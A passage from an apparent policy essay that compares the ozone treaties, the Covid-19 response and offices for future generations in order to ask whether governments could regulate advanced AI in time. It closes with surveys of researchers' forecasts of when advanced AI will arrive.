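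The 1978 ban also changed what American companies wanted from a treaty. They had already lost most of the aerosol market, so international limits would hurt them less, and they could gain more from selling substitutes abroad. DuPont warned that a phase-out needed as many members as possible, or production would move to countries outside it. The protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members addressed that danger, because a country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers.

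Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, credits the ozone treaty's success to credible sanctions, good enforcement and a clear goal. Kyoto had no comparable sanctions. Barrett does not think climate negotiators could simply copy the ozone treaty's trade restrictions. Nearly all traded goods take energy to make, so a ban strong enough to protect the climate would disrupt much of world commerce, and few governments would believe a threat to impose it. In work on treaty enforcement, Barrett argues that a treaty covering everything is only as strong as its weakest part, and proposes separate agreements for individual gases and industries, each with suitable enforcement.

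The Kigali Amendment fits this approach. Its limits on one family of gases should prevent 0.3°C to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). That is at least ten times Nordhaus and Boyer's estimate for the Kyoto Protocol, which was meant to cover six kinds of gas and most of the economy.

Voters could also picture the harm from ozone loss more easily than the harm from climate change. A 1971 estimate linked each 1% loss of ozone to 7,000 additional cases of skin cancer a year, and anyone who sunbathed could imagine getting it. Forecasts in the 1990s put the worst climate damage in other countries and later decades, and some suggested that American farmers would benefit. People did not need to care about the distant future to support ozone controls, although later generations gained most from them.

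### Starting weak and tightening later

The ozone treaties suggest that governments could sign a weak AI treaty now and strengthen it as they learn more. The Vienna Convention set no limits on CFCs, but its members agreed within two years to halve their use and within five to phase out several of them. A weak first treaty can persuade reluctant countries to join and get officials used to sharing data.

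Weak treaties do not always tighten, though. The climate convention was just as weak at the start, and after 34 years its members' pledges are still far too small. Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025) quotes Inger Andersen, head of the UN Environment Programme, as saying that countries have "had three attempts" under the Paris Agreement and missed each time. Barrett also argues that a series of short-term protocols gives countries little reason to invest in new technology. A factory takes years to pay for itself, and its owner cannot tell what the next protocol will require. The CFC phase-out, by contrast, gave DuPont a firm date after which customers would need its substitutes.

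Even the ozone schedule would be slow for short AI timelines. If countries had signed a convention on AI in 1985 and followed the same schedule, and advanced AI had arrived five years later, limits would have been in force for about a year and members would have just agreed on a full ban. But the deadlines for halving and ending the dangerous activity would still have been eight and ten years away.

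Limits on AI might take effect sooner than the ozone limits did. Countries needed years to replace refrigerators and rebuild factories, while a company can stop training a model in a day. The time spent on decisions would then matter most. The ozone treaty took two years to go from a convention to limits and another two to come into force. An AI treaty could save time later by copying the ozone treaty's adjustment procedure, so that members could lower a limit on computing power within months. They would still have to negotiate the first version, which would need to provide for inspectors and include the main AI-developing countries from the beginning.

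A weak first treaty is also more dangerous for AI than for ozone. Ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere kept increasing until about 2000, thirteen years after the Montreal Protocol, but the ozone layer can still recover. If an AI treaty is still too weak when developers build a system that nobody can control, its members may have no chance to strengthen it.

### Waiting for a visible shock

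The ozone hole is the best-known example of a shock that moved governments to act. Scientists reported it in 1985, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Sunstein writes that the discovery transformed the politics of the negotiations. This history encourages hope that a frightening but limited AI accident would also move governments to act.

When the ozone hole was reported, Molina and Rowland had already published eleven years earlier, the United States had banned most CFC aerosols, and it had supported international controls since 1983. European governments, whose producers had less to gain from substitutes, still wanted only a freeze in 1987 despite the hole. The hole seems to have sped up a treaty that was already becoming cheap for the United States. Floods and heatwaves have not had a similar effect on climate policy, because the remedy costs more and each disaster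 has several causes.

The ozone treaty took effect four years after the hole was discovered. If an AI accident came three years before the point of no return, negotiators working at that speed would be a year late, and unlike the ozone negotiators, they might not have ten years of research and a national ban to build on. The ozone hole was also an unusually convenient warning, because satellites could show its size, it left decades in which to act, and it did little immediate harm. An AI accident might be easy to dismiss as one company's mistake, or it might be the very catastrophe a treaty was meant to prevent.

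A country can act faster alone than through a treaty. The EPA based its 1978 ban on an existing toxic substances law, without waiting for a treaty or the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. Like CFC producers, the most capable AI developers are few. Most are in the United States and China, so restrictions there would cover much of the danger. But European producers gained market share when the United States restricted CFCs alone, and an AI company would fear losing market share to foreign competitors in the same way. DuPont could expect to recover its losses by selling a replacement for CFCs. An AI company that gives up a more capable model has no equally profitable product to sell instead, so its position is closer to an oil company's than to DuPont's.

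## Covid-19: neglect before the emergency, speed during it

A common reply to the pacing problem is that governments move fast once a danger is plain, as many did in 2020. Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief law less than three months after the first reports of Covid-19, and regulators authorised vaccines before the end of the year. But governments had neglected preparation for years, and many imposed restrictions too late to prevent a large first wave.

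### Warnings and spending before 2020

SARS, a closely related coronavirus, killed nearly 800 people in 2002–2003, and another, MERS, appeared in 2012. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people.

The main US federal grants that help states and cities prepare for health emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2019, even before adjusting for inflation. British officials believed that their country was well prepared, but they had too little testing capacity to see how far the virus had spread, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*.

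### What voters reward

One reason for the neglect may be that voters do not reward preparation. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this using data from nearly all of the 3,141 counties in the United States. They collected the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, the damage from natural disasters, and federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in the three years before each election. They compared each county with itself across elections and removed nationwide swings, so that neither a county's usual loyalties nor a popular president could produce the result.

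Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Voters seem to have liked relief because it paid them personally. They rewarded compensation for farmers' lost crops, for example, but not grants to local governments for clearing debris. Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years, so short memories do not explain the result.

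The neglect was expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimated the return on preparedness as follows:

1. Disasters caused an average of $47.0 billion in damage in the three years before each of the 1996, 2000 and 2004 elections. Healy and Malhotra call such a three-year period an election cycle.
2. Spending 1% more on preparedness over the previous two cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage by 0.105%, or $49.4 million.
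3. Each extra dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle.
4. If protection wears out by 6% a year and the discount rate is 4%, the benefit in each cycle is worth about two thirds of the benefit in the cycle four years earlier. Added together, the benefits come to about $15.

The single-cycle return has a wide margin of error, from roughly $1.60 to $13. The next dollar may also do less good than the average one, since governments probably fund the most urgent projects first. Even so, between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million a year on preparedness.

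A disaster can increase public support for preparation, but perhaps not for long. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top priority. Part of the drop may be because the later figure counted only one choice per resident instead of two.

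Later research supports a more favourable view of voters. A study by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, described in WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), suggests that people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information about its advantages, whether or not they have lived through a disaster. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators underestimate public support for it. Healy and Malhotra also found tentative evidence of such support in Project Impact, a programme that gave 57 communities up to $1 million each and involved local businesses and leaders. Relative to 1996, the Democrats, who had introduced the programme, did 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties than elsewhere in 2000, although other differences between the counties could explain the gap.

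Politicians may therefore be able to win votes with preparation that people can see. Pandemic prevention is a harder case than the ones in these studies, because voters can't see a prevented outbreak the way they can see a levee.

### Emergency powers

The governments that had prepared so little then acted at a speed they rarely approach in ordinary years:

| Date | Event | Days since first report |
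|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan reports a cluster of unexplained pneumonia | 0 |
| 23 January 2020 | China locks down Wuhan | 23 |
| 9 March | Italy announces a national lockdown | 69 |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | 71 |
| 23 March | Britain announces a mandatory lockdown | 83 |
| 27 March | The US relief law, the CARES Act, takes effect | 87 |
| 2 December | Britain authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 337 |
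| 11 December | The United States authorises the same vaccine | 346 |

Senators introduced the CARES Act on 19 March, the Senate passed it 96 to 0 six days later, and the president signed it two days after that. It cost more than five times as much as Shulman and Thornley's ten-year programme against global catastrophes, though much of the spending was transfers to households and firms.

British and American officials could act quickly during Covid-19 because legislators had already given them emergency powers, in laws that set out when they could skip the usual steps. British ministers imposed the lockdown in England under a public health law from 1984, without waiting for Parliament to vote on the regulations. American regulators used a procedure that lets them authorise a medical product before full approval.

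Acting quickly reduced scrutiny of government decisions. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that ministers often sidelined the Cabinet, and that people confused official advice with binding law, which sometimes made the rules practically impossible for the police to enforce. It recommends time limits on emergency powers and regular reports to parliaments on their use.

The vaccine took less than a year partly because scientists had already done much of the work. They had studied coronaviruses since SARS and had spent decades developing mRNA technology, which the first authorised vaccine used. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March 2020, about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

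Governments sometimes responded slowly even when the danger was plain. In autumn 2020, British governments knew what the virus could do and had already imposed one lockdown, yet the Inquiry found that most of them again acted too late or too weakly. They did better in 2021, when they delayed lifting restrictions after the Delta variant appeared.

### How delay multiplies an epidemic

Eighty-three days is very fast for a government and very slow for a virus. If cases double every d days, the number after t days is

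N(t) = N(0) × 2^(t/d).

With a doubling time of three days, a three-week delay allows seven doublings, so there are 2^7 = 128 times as many cases. A hundred infections become 12,800. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Delay | Cases double every 3 days | Cases double every 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5 times as many | 2 times as many |
| 2 weeks | 25 times as many | 4 times as many |
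| 3 weeks | 128 times as many | 8 times as many |

Early studies, mostly of China, estimated that Covid-19 cases doubled every five to seven days. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) found that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before governments introduced restrictions. An official who trusted the early estimates would have greatly underestimated the danger of a three-week delay.

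Officials also had to wait to find out whether a measure worked. Infected people took about five days to develop symptoms and often another five to reach hospital, where Britain then did most of its testing. On 13 March the government told people with symptoms to isolate, but confirmed cases kept growing at the old rate for about nine days and rose eightfold. If a government waited to see the result of a mild measure before trying a stronger one, cases could therefore double three times during each wait.

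### What a week was worth

Knock and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, fitted a model of the epidemic to English data on hospital patients, deaths, tests and antibodies. They then reran it with the first lockdown a week earlier or later:

| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths in England to 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
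| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

Researchers who used other models also estimated that earlier action would have prevented many deaths. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* estimates that an earlier lockdown in England would have prevented about 34,000 deaths by 1 June and could have shortened full lockdown from 69 days to 35. For Italy, *Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation* estimates that there would have been 12,800 fewer deaths, a 44% reduction. In the United States, Sen Pei and colleagues estimated that acting a week earlier would have prevented 32,335 deaths by 3 May, and that acting two weeks earlier would have prevented 59,351, according to Lab Manager's *59,000 US Lives May Have Been Saved*.

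The British figure became controversial after the Inquiry wrote that modelling had "established" that a lockdown a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the word hid the model's uncertainty, and that the modellers had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The Inquiry's secretary, Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive, but stood by the finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives.

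In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), Wood, Wit and colleagues make the more basic objection that deaths lag infections by about three weeks, so deaths can keep rising after infections have started to fall. They used the dates of deaths in ten countries to work out when people had caught the virus. In most waves, infections peaked before a full lockdown began, or fell without one. Only Belgium's first lockdown and Italy's second coincided with a peak in infections.

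For England, Wood and Wit have independent support from a survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had started. They argue that Knock and colleagues' model showed infections surging until the eve of lockdown because it let contact between people change course only at a few dates that matched government decisions. When Wood and Wit refitted the model with more flexible contact rates and changed several other assumptions, the surge disappeared.

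If Wood and colleagues are right, the estimates overstate what compulsion achieved, but early action could still have saved many lives, because the voluntary changes that stopped the epidemic's growth in late March could have stopped it sooner if people had made them earlier. *Comparing the impact on COVID‐19 mortality of self‐imposed behavior change* separates the effects of compulsion and voluntary change in Spain, which recorded 23,467 deaths in its first 50 days. In its model, there would have been 3,487 deaths if the government had locked down two weeks earlier, and 11,430 if people had changed their behaviour equally early without compulsion. In the Inquiry's view, too, earlier advice might have made the mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

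An earlier lockdown might have only delayed some of the deaths, because it would have left more people without immunity when the next wave arrived, as Knock and colleagues acknowledge. But a vaccine might have prevented deaths that were delayed beyond December 2020.

The cost of the response is also in dispute. Wood and colleagues divide £1 trillion in borrowing and lost output by at most 3 million years of life saved, or more than £300,000 per year of life. Britain's health service normally pays up to about £30,000. The comparison overstates the cost of the restrictions, because a frightened public would have cut its spending anyway, but it does show how expensive a late response can be. If an earlier lockdown could really have been half as long, it would have been cheaper as well as safer.

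### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

Governments were much slower to agree on rules for the next pandemic. Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, proposed a treaty in November 2020. WHO members decided a year later to negotiate one by May 2024, missed that deadline, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it will not take effect until 60 countries have ratified it. The United States, which had announced that it would leave WHO, withdrew from the negotiations before they ended.

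Countries cannot yet sign the agreement because they have not finished its annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in exchange would get a fair share of the vaccines and treatments that companies develop from them. According to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, rich countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences. Developing countries would then have no way to hold a company to its side of the exchange.

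Members missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex and extended the talks (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*). After the September round, some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November, members aimed to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Even if they succeed, more than seven years will have passed since the reports from Wuhan, and countries will still need to ratify the agreement.

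### Preparedness budgets after the pandemic

In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests, protective equipment and early warning for future pandemics. Congress never funded most of it. Federal preparedness grants to states and cities rose to $735 million in 2023, but after inflation that was less than half their 2002 level. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million.

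One would expect this from Healy and Malhotra's results. The same Congress that approved $2.2 trillion within days, when voters were losing their jobs, had little to gain from spending 3% as much to prevent the next pandemic. It is hard to imagine a country surviving a more vivid warning than Covid-19, which killed more than a million Americans.

### When emergency speed is enough

Most governments acted too late to stop the virus from spreading around the world. That chance had probably gone by February 2020, before Europe or the United States imposed serious restrictions. Governments could still save many lives, because nearly everyone survived the first wave and they could use what they had learned against later ones. By May 2023, WHO's official count of deaths, generally considered too low, had reached almost 0.1% of the world's population.

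Governments also had tools that worked. Staying at home required no new technology, and vaccine makers could draw on decades of research. Without those tools, a parliament that could pass a law in a week would have had few effective measures to enact.

If a government responds too late to a danger like Covid-19, people die, but it can do better next time. An existential catastrophe allows no second attempt. Suppose a government has a 70% chance of responding in time to any given emergency. If failure means extinction, the first such emergency carries a 30% chance of extinction, however quickly the government would have learned from its mistakes.

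The nearest equivalent of a lockdown for AI would be an order to stop training a model or switch it off. A government could issue one within hours if it had the legal power, knew which data centres to close and could still stop the system. The equivalent of a vaccine would be a proven way to control AI far more capable than people. Nobody has one, and an emergency law cannot supply it. Legislators would have to create the powers to stop a dangerous system, and hire people who know how to use them, while the danger still looked remote to most voters.

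## Offices and assemblies for future generations

Several countries have created offices to make governments pay more attention to distant risks and future generations. Israel and Hungary appointed commissioners who could delay other officials' decisions, but abolished or downgraded both posts within about five years. Finland and Wales set up mostly advisory bodies, which still exist.

### Why governments favour the short term

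In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill attribute political short-termism to politicians' lack of knowledge about the future, their lack of motivation to protect it, and institutional rules that deny them the means to do so.

Lack of knowledge can make neglect of the future reasonable, because an uncertain benefit is worth less than a certain one. But people also misjudge things they could have found out. John and MacAskill suggest that in early 2020 officials may have assumed the new coronavirus would be about as dangerous as SARS or MERS, when they could have forecast its danger from how fast it spread and how many patients it killed.

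A well-informed politician may still not care enough about future generations. People are impatient, and the friends and relatives they care about most are alive now. A minister who knows that a dam will fail in eighty years may prefer to spend the repair money on a hospital that their own family will use.

Institutions can keep even a politician who understands and cares about long-term problems from acting on them. Elections come every few years, and voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness. Legislators usually estimate a bill's cost over a decade at most, so they can push costs past the end of that period. Caney writes in *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term* that in 1981 Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, reportedly saw no point in spending political capital on the long-term funding of Social Security, "some other guy's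 problem in 2010".

Researchers disagree about how much of political short-termism is impatience. John and MacAskill report a broad consensus that political actors value benefits less simply because they come later. González-Ricoy, in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, cites a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, who found that people valued future lives less mainly because they doubted that those people would exist or that the investment would reach them. Once Frederick accounted for that doubt, the difference disappeared. González-Ricoy also notes that democracies vary greatly in how much they borrow, spend on education and protect their forests. Since all of them hold elections, elections alone cannot explain why some plan further ahead than others.

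### When favouring the present is not wrong

González-Ricoy accepts two of the usual reasons for discounting future benefits: later generations may be richer, and money spent on a distant benefit could have earned a return elsewhere.

Short-termism is wrong, in this account, when it wastes resources or violates a duty. One estimate puts the long-term social gain from a dollar of preschool education for disadvantaged African-American children at $12.20, even after discounting at 5% a year, so a government that refuses to spend the dollar wastes resources. González-Ricoy argues that we have a duty to give today's children equality with ourselves, but owe people not yet born only enough for a decent life.

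That standard fits public debt and pollution better than extinction. If humanity dies out, there will be no later generation to have too little. Anyone who accepts only González-Ricoy's duties would therefore have to object to extinction mainly for the sake of people already alive.

### Israel and Hungary

The Israeli parliament, the Knesset, created its Commission for Future Generations in March 2001, five months after Yosef Lapid introduced the bill. The first and only commissioner was Shlomo Shoham, a judge who had been legal adviser to a Knesset committee. In a paper that the World Future Council put online in 2016, the Knesset Commission for Future Generations set out its powers:

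- The Knesset had to send the commissioner every bill, and its committees had to send most regulations.
- Committee chairs had to invite the commissioner to debates on any bill that he considered important to future generations, and give him reasonable time to gather data.
- A summary of his opinion went to the full Knesset with the bill.
- Government bodies and state enterprises had to give him the information he needed, unless a minister objected on grounds such as national security.

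The commissioner could delay legislation through his right to preparation time, which FDSD's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) describes as perhaps his most significant power. He also sat on the steering committee for a new mandatory pension law, after poor forecasts had left pension funds in deficit. The commission had its own line in the Knesset's budget, but it closed in 2006 after a single five-year term. Shoham later gave its cost as one of the reasons.

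Hungary's parliament created a commissioner in 2008 to protect future generations' constitutional right to a healthy environment. The commissioner could suspend administrative orders and ask the Constitutional Court to act. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won power in 2010 and abolished the post by law the next year. A deputy of the new Commissioner for Fundamental Rights took over responsibility for future generations.

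### Finland's Committee for the Future

Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Its members are ordinary MPs who study long-term trends and respond to the government's reports on the future. The committee cannot block a bill. In *Representing future generations*, John describes it as a think tank within parliament.

The committee has outlived many governments, perhaps because they have had little reason to abolish it. Other countries have copied it. Before the Welsh election of May 2026, Derek Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, asked for a similar committee there, according to Business News Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner Calls for 'Committee for the Future'*.

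### The Welsh commissioner and the 2015 Act

The Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 requires Welsh public bodies to work towards seven goals, such as a healthier and more equal Wales, and to balance short-term against long-term needs. It also created a commissioner to advise them. The commissioner's strongest power is to review a public body under section 20 of the Act. The body must take part and respond to the recommendations, but need not follow them.

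Calvin Jones, an economist, told the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, that the office had £1.6 million a year to guide almost £30 billion of public spending. That is about £1 for every £19,000. The committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) concluded that the office was generally good value, but that progress under the Act was mixed and too slow. Nobody had used the Act to overturn a public body's decision in court. Commissioners had carried out only two section 20 reviews in a decade, though there has since been a third, Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026).

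The Act is most often credited with the cancellation of a motorway, a 14-mile M4 relief road that the Welsh Government wanted to build around Newport. Sophie Howe, then the commissioner, objected that the road was a short-term answer to congestion. *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism* (Clark, 2018) reports that in April 2018 the government called her criticism "wholly unwarranted". A public inquiry then found a "compelling case" for the road, but Mark Drakeford, the new First Minister, rejected it in June 2019.

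Fisher, a journalist, calls Howe's intervention a major factor. Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019) reports that Drakeford himself gave cost and environmental damage as his reasons. The estimated cost had risen to £1.57 billion, and ministers thought the road would take too much money from other priorities. Drakeford said he would have refused even an affordable road because of the harm to protected wetlands. Howe may have made the refusal easier to defend, but a government short of money might well have reached the same decision without her.

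The cancellation of the M4 relief road may not last. In October 2026 a new Welsh Government ordered an 18-month study of road-based solutions (Welsh Government, *Plans for third Menai crossing and roads-based solution for M4 around Newport*). Later that month Labour, which had cancelled the road while in government, called for a relief road and tabled a Senedd motion calling the new plans inadequate (Groves, 2026, *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans*). Campaigners warned that the concerns about cost and the environment remained (Mansfield, 2026, *Campaigners condemn Labour’s U-turn over M4 relief road*).

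Price reports in *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* that a seaweed farm in Pembrokeshire relied on the Act when it successfully appealed against a short-term licence.

Walker, the commissioner, failed to persuade the Welsh Government to ring-fence money for preventing problems such as ill health. The Auditor General urged ministers to explore this and other ways of encouraging prevention, but the government rejected that recommendation in 2025. It said earmarking makes it harder for local bodies to manage their own budgets, and that it could not easily separate prevention from other spending. Both objections are reasonable, but the decision leaves prevention competing each year with more urgent demands, which is the problem the Act was meant to solve.

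### The UN declaration

UN members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, alongside the broader Pact for the Future. They promised to take later generations' interests into account, but the declaration is not binding and gives no one the power to enforce it. The UN Secretary-General had proposed a special envoy for future generations, and Price still described the post as a proposal in February 2026. Members plan to review their progress at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2028.

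### John and MacAskill's proposals

John and MacAskill want governments to create research institutes that follow long-term trends and estimate the effects of policies. Professional associations could choose the researchers, so that politicians could not fill the posts with allies. Legislators could be required to respond to the findings. The American precedent is the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful. By one estimate, its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion.

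Another proposal is a permanent futures assembly of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen at random, who would advise the government on behalf of later generations. Members would serve for about two years on a salary like a legislator's, and would not need to win elections or please donors. Ireland's citizens' assembly, set up in 2016, prompted the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion and helped shape the country's climate plan. But its members spoke for themselves, and no government has yet asked an assembly to speak only for future generations.

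John and MacAskill's third proposal would require anyone who introduces a bill with significant effects beyond the next two to four years to publish a posterity impact statement. A British bill introduced by Lord Bird would have required public bodies to look at least 25 years ahead. John and MacAskill want no limit on how far ahead effects are considered, and they want them counted without discounting them merely because they come later. Legislators whose bills would do long-term harm could suffer embarrassment or, in a stricter version, have to pay an insurance premium against the damage.

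Suppose a bill brings a benefit of £1 billion now and causes £3 billion of damage in 40 years. A 25-year assessment would miss the damage entirely. An open-ended one would count it, but the result would still depend on the discount rate:

| Discount rate | Present value of the damage | Does the bill pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% (Nordhaus) | £0.35 billion | Yes |
| 4% (Nordhaus without pure time preference) | £0.62 billion | Yes |
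| 1.3% (Stern without pure time preference) | £1.79 billion | No |

Removing pure time preference would therefore not be enough to stop the bill if officials used Nordhaus's other assumptions. They would still have to agree on how much richer people will become and how much less an extra pound will matter to them.

The most radical proposal is an upper house for future generations. Bills would need the approval of both this house and a lower house representing the living. Members of the upper house would be citizens and experts chosen at random. Their pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later. A future upper house might set the pensions, knowing that a later one would judge it in turn. In his talk, John acknowledges the practical objection that people want a secure income in old age. John and MacAskill call the idea speculative and expect it to need decades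 of preparation.

### Who holds the proxies to account?

Future people cannot choose or dismiss their representatives. An official who speaks for them can therefore pursue a private cause, or be wrong, without answering to the people who will suffer. Present voters can't easily remove the official either, if the post is properly independent. González-Ricoy cites the philosopher Anja Karnein's warning that officials may use the supposed interests of future generations to escape their duties to people alive now.

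One reply is that officials may perhaps act for future people without their consent if doing so is in those people's interest, as a doctor may operate on an unconscious patient. But doctors usually agree about what harms a patient, and the patient may wake up and complain. Howe and the Welsh Government both claimed to be following the 2015 Act, yet disagreed about what it meant for the M4. Advocates for future generations could also disagree about whether to demand a pause in AI or seek faster progress so that later generations inherit better medicine.

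González-Ricoy suggests giving officials a narrow task and letting parliament control their budget. These limits make abuse harder, but they bring back the electoral pressure that independence was supposed to remove. González-Ricoy adds that existing institutions need justification too, since they can harm future people without giving them any say.

The objection applies less to research institutes and assemblies that only advise, because elected politicians still decide. But advisory bodies lack the main advantage of the median-voting experiment, in which the group's decision bound everyone. González-Ricoy generally prefers rules that constrain politicians, such as earmarked taxes and constitutional duties that courts can enforce. In survey experiments by Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews, such constraints increased support for long-term investment, whereas giving control to independent bodies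 had no detectable effect. People apparently had little idea what the independent officials would do.

### Strong bodies and weak ones

John and MacAskill conclude from Israel and Hungary that powerful offices are still too partisan to survive a change of government. Two academics gave the Senedd committee a similar warning about Israel. Yet advisory bodies have closed too:

| Body | Years | Strongest power | Fate |
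|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment | 1972–1995 | Advice | Abolished |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | 1993– | Advice | Still exists |
| UK Sustainable Development Commission | 2000–2011 | Advice | Abolished |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | 2001–2006 | Delaying bills | Abolished |
| Hungary's commissioner | 2008–2012 | Suspending administrative orders | Downgraded |
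| Wales's commissioner | 2016– | Requiring a response | Still exists |

Both bodies that could delay decisions lost their powers, but there are too few cases to conclude that they lost them because they were powerful. Hungary's new government also changed many other institutions. Congress used the American office's studies for more than twenty years before abolishing it, so not every weak body was ignored.

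The Senedd committee wants to let the Welsh commissioner start legal challenges, and to move the power to appoint and fund the commissioner from the government to the Senedd. The commissioner could then challenge ministers without depending on them for money, and judges would make the final decision.

### If advanced AI is a few years away

Legislators can create offices for future generations quickly, as the Knesset did in five months, but changing how officials think takes much longer. Welsh ministers described the 2015 Act as the start of a 20-year programme, and six years after it passed, a Senedd committee was still examining barriers to implementing it. If advanced AI arrived five years after a country passed a similar law, the programme would be only a quarter complete, and a pension that rewards good decisions decades later would not help.

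Short timelines also change what these bodies are for. If the danger is five years away, most of the people it would harm are already alive and many can vote, so they need a proxy less. But politicians may still know too little about it, and institutional rules may still stop them from acting.

A research office could help with the first of these problems if it already had staff who understood AI. The Welsh commissioner's office has begun to cover AI, with a chapter in Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). But an office would need access to private companies to be useful on AI. The Welsh duties apply to public bodies, and the Israeli commissioner could demand information only from the state and organisations connected to it. A power of delay like the Israeli commissioner's could also do harm, since it would hold up a safety law but not the release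 of a new model.

In the earlier example of a nine-year response, people spent four of those years arguing about whether the danger was real. A trusted research office that halved that time would shorten the response to seven years. That would be fast enough if advanced AI were eight years away, but not if it were five.

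## Forecasts of advanced AI, 2014 to 2026

Forecasts of advanced AI now leave governments much less time to prepare than they did a decade ago. In 2016 the typical AI researcher saw a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In November 2026 one group of forecasters expected that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would arrive during 2027. The milestones differ, and both dates may be wrong, but a danger once expected to face later generations may now arrive within a single term of office.

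### Surveys of AI researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes an early poll of about 170 people, first reported in 2014. Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

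AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since run four larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The surveys use the same name for a harder milestone, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The sample sizes below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

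| Survey | Respondents | Year by which the median gives a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The median forecast wait shrank from 45 years to 18 in the eight years between the first survey and the last. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that researchers in 2023 also gave the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. A government worried about an early arrival therefore had reason to prepare well before the median date approached.

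Forecasts depend heavily on the question. In the December 2024 survey, the median date by which machines could take over every occupation was 2098, which is 56 years later than the date by which they could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Machines that could do every task could also do every job, so the two dates ought to be close. The organisers do not know why they are so far apart. Many respondents probably have no settled date in mind.

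The survey was also out of date when it appeared in September 2026, more than 18 months after researchers answered it. About 10% of the 19,874 people invited had responded. The organisers think they reached too few researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less of their work.

In a smaller October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 22% said AI could already match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Another 44% expected this within five years, but 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. If experts can't agree whether AI has already reached a milestone, a law that takes effect at that milestone will need to define it more precisely.

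### The length of tasks AI can do

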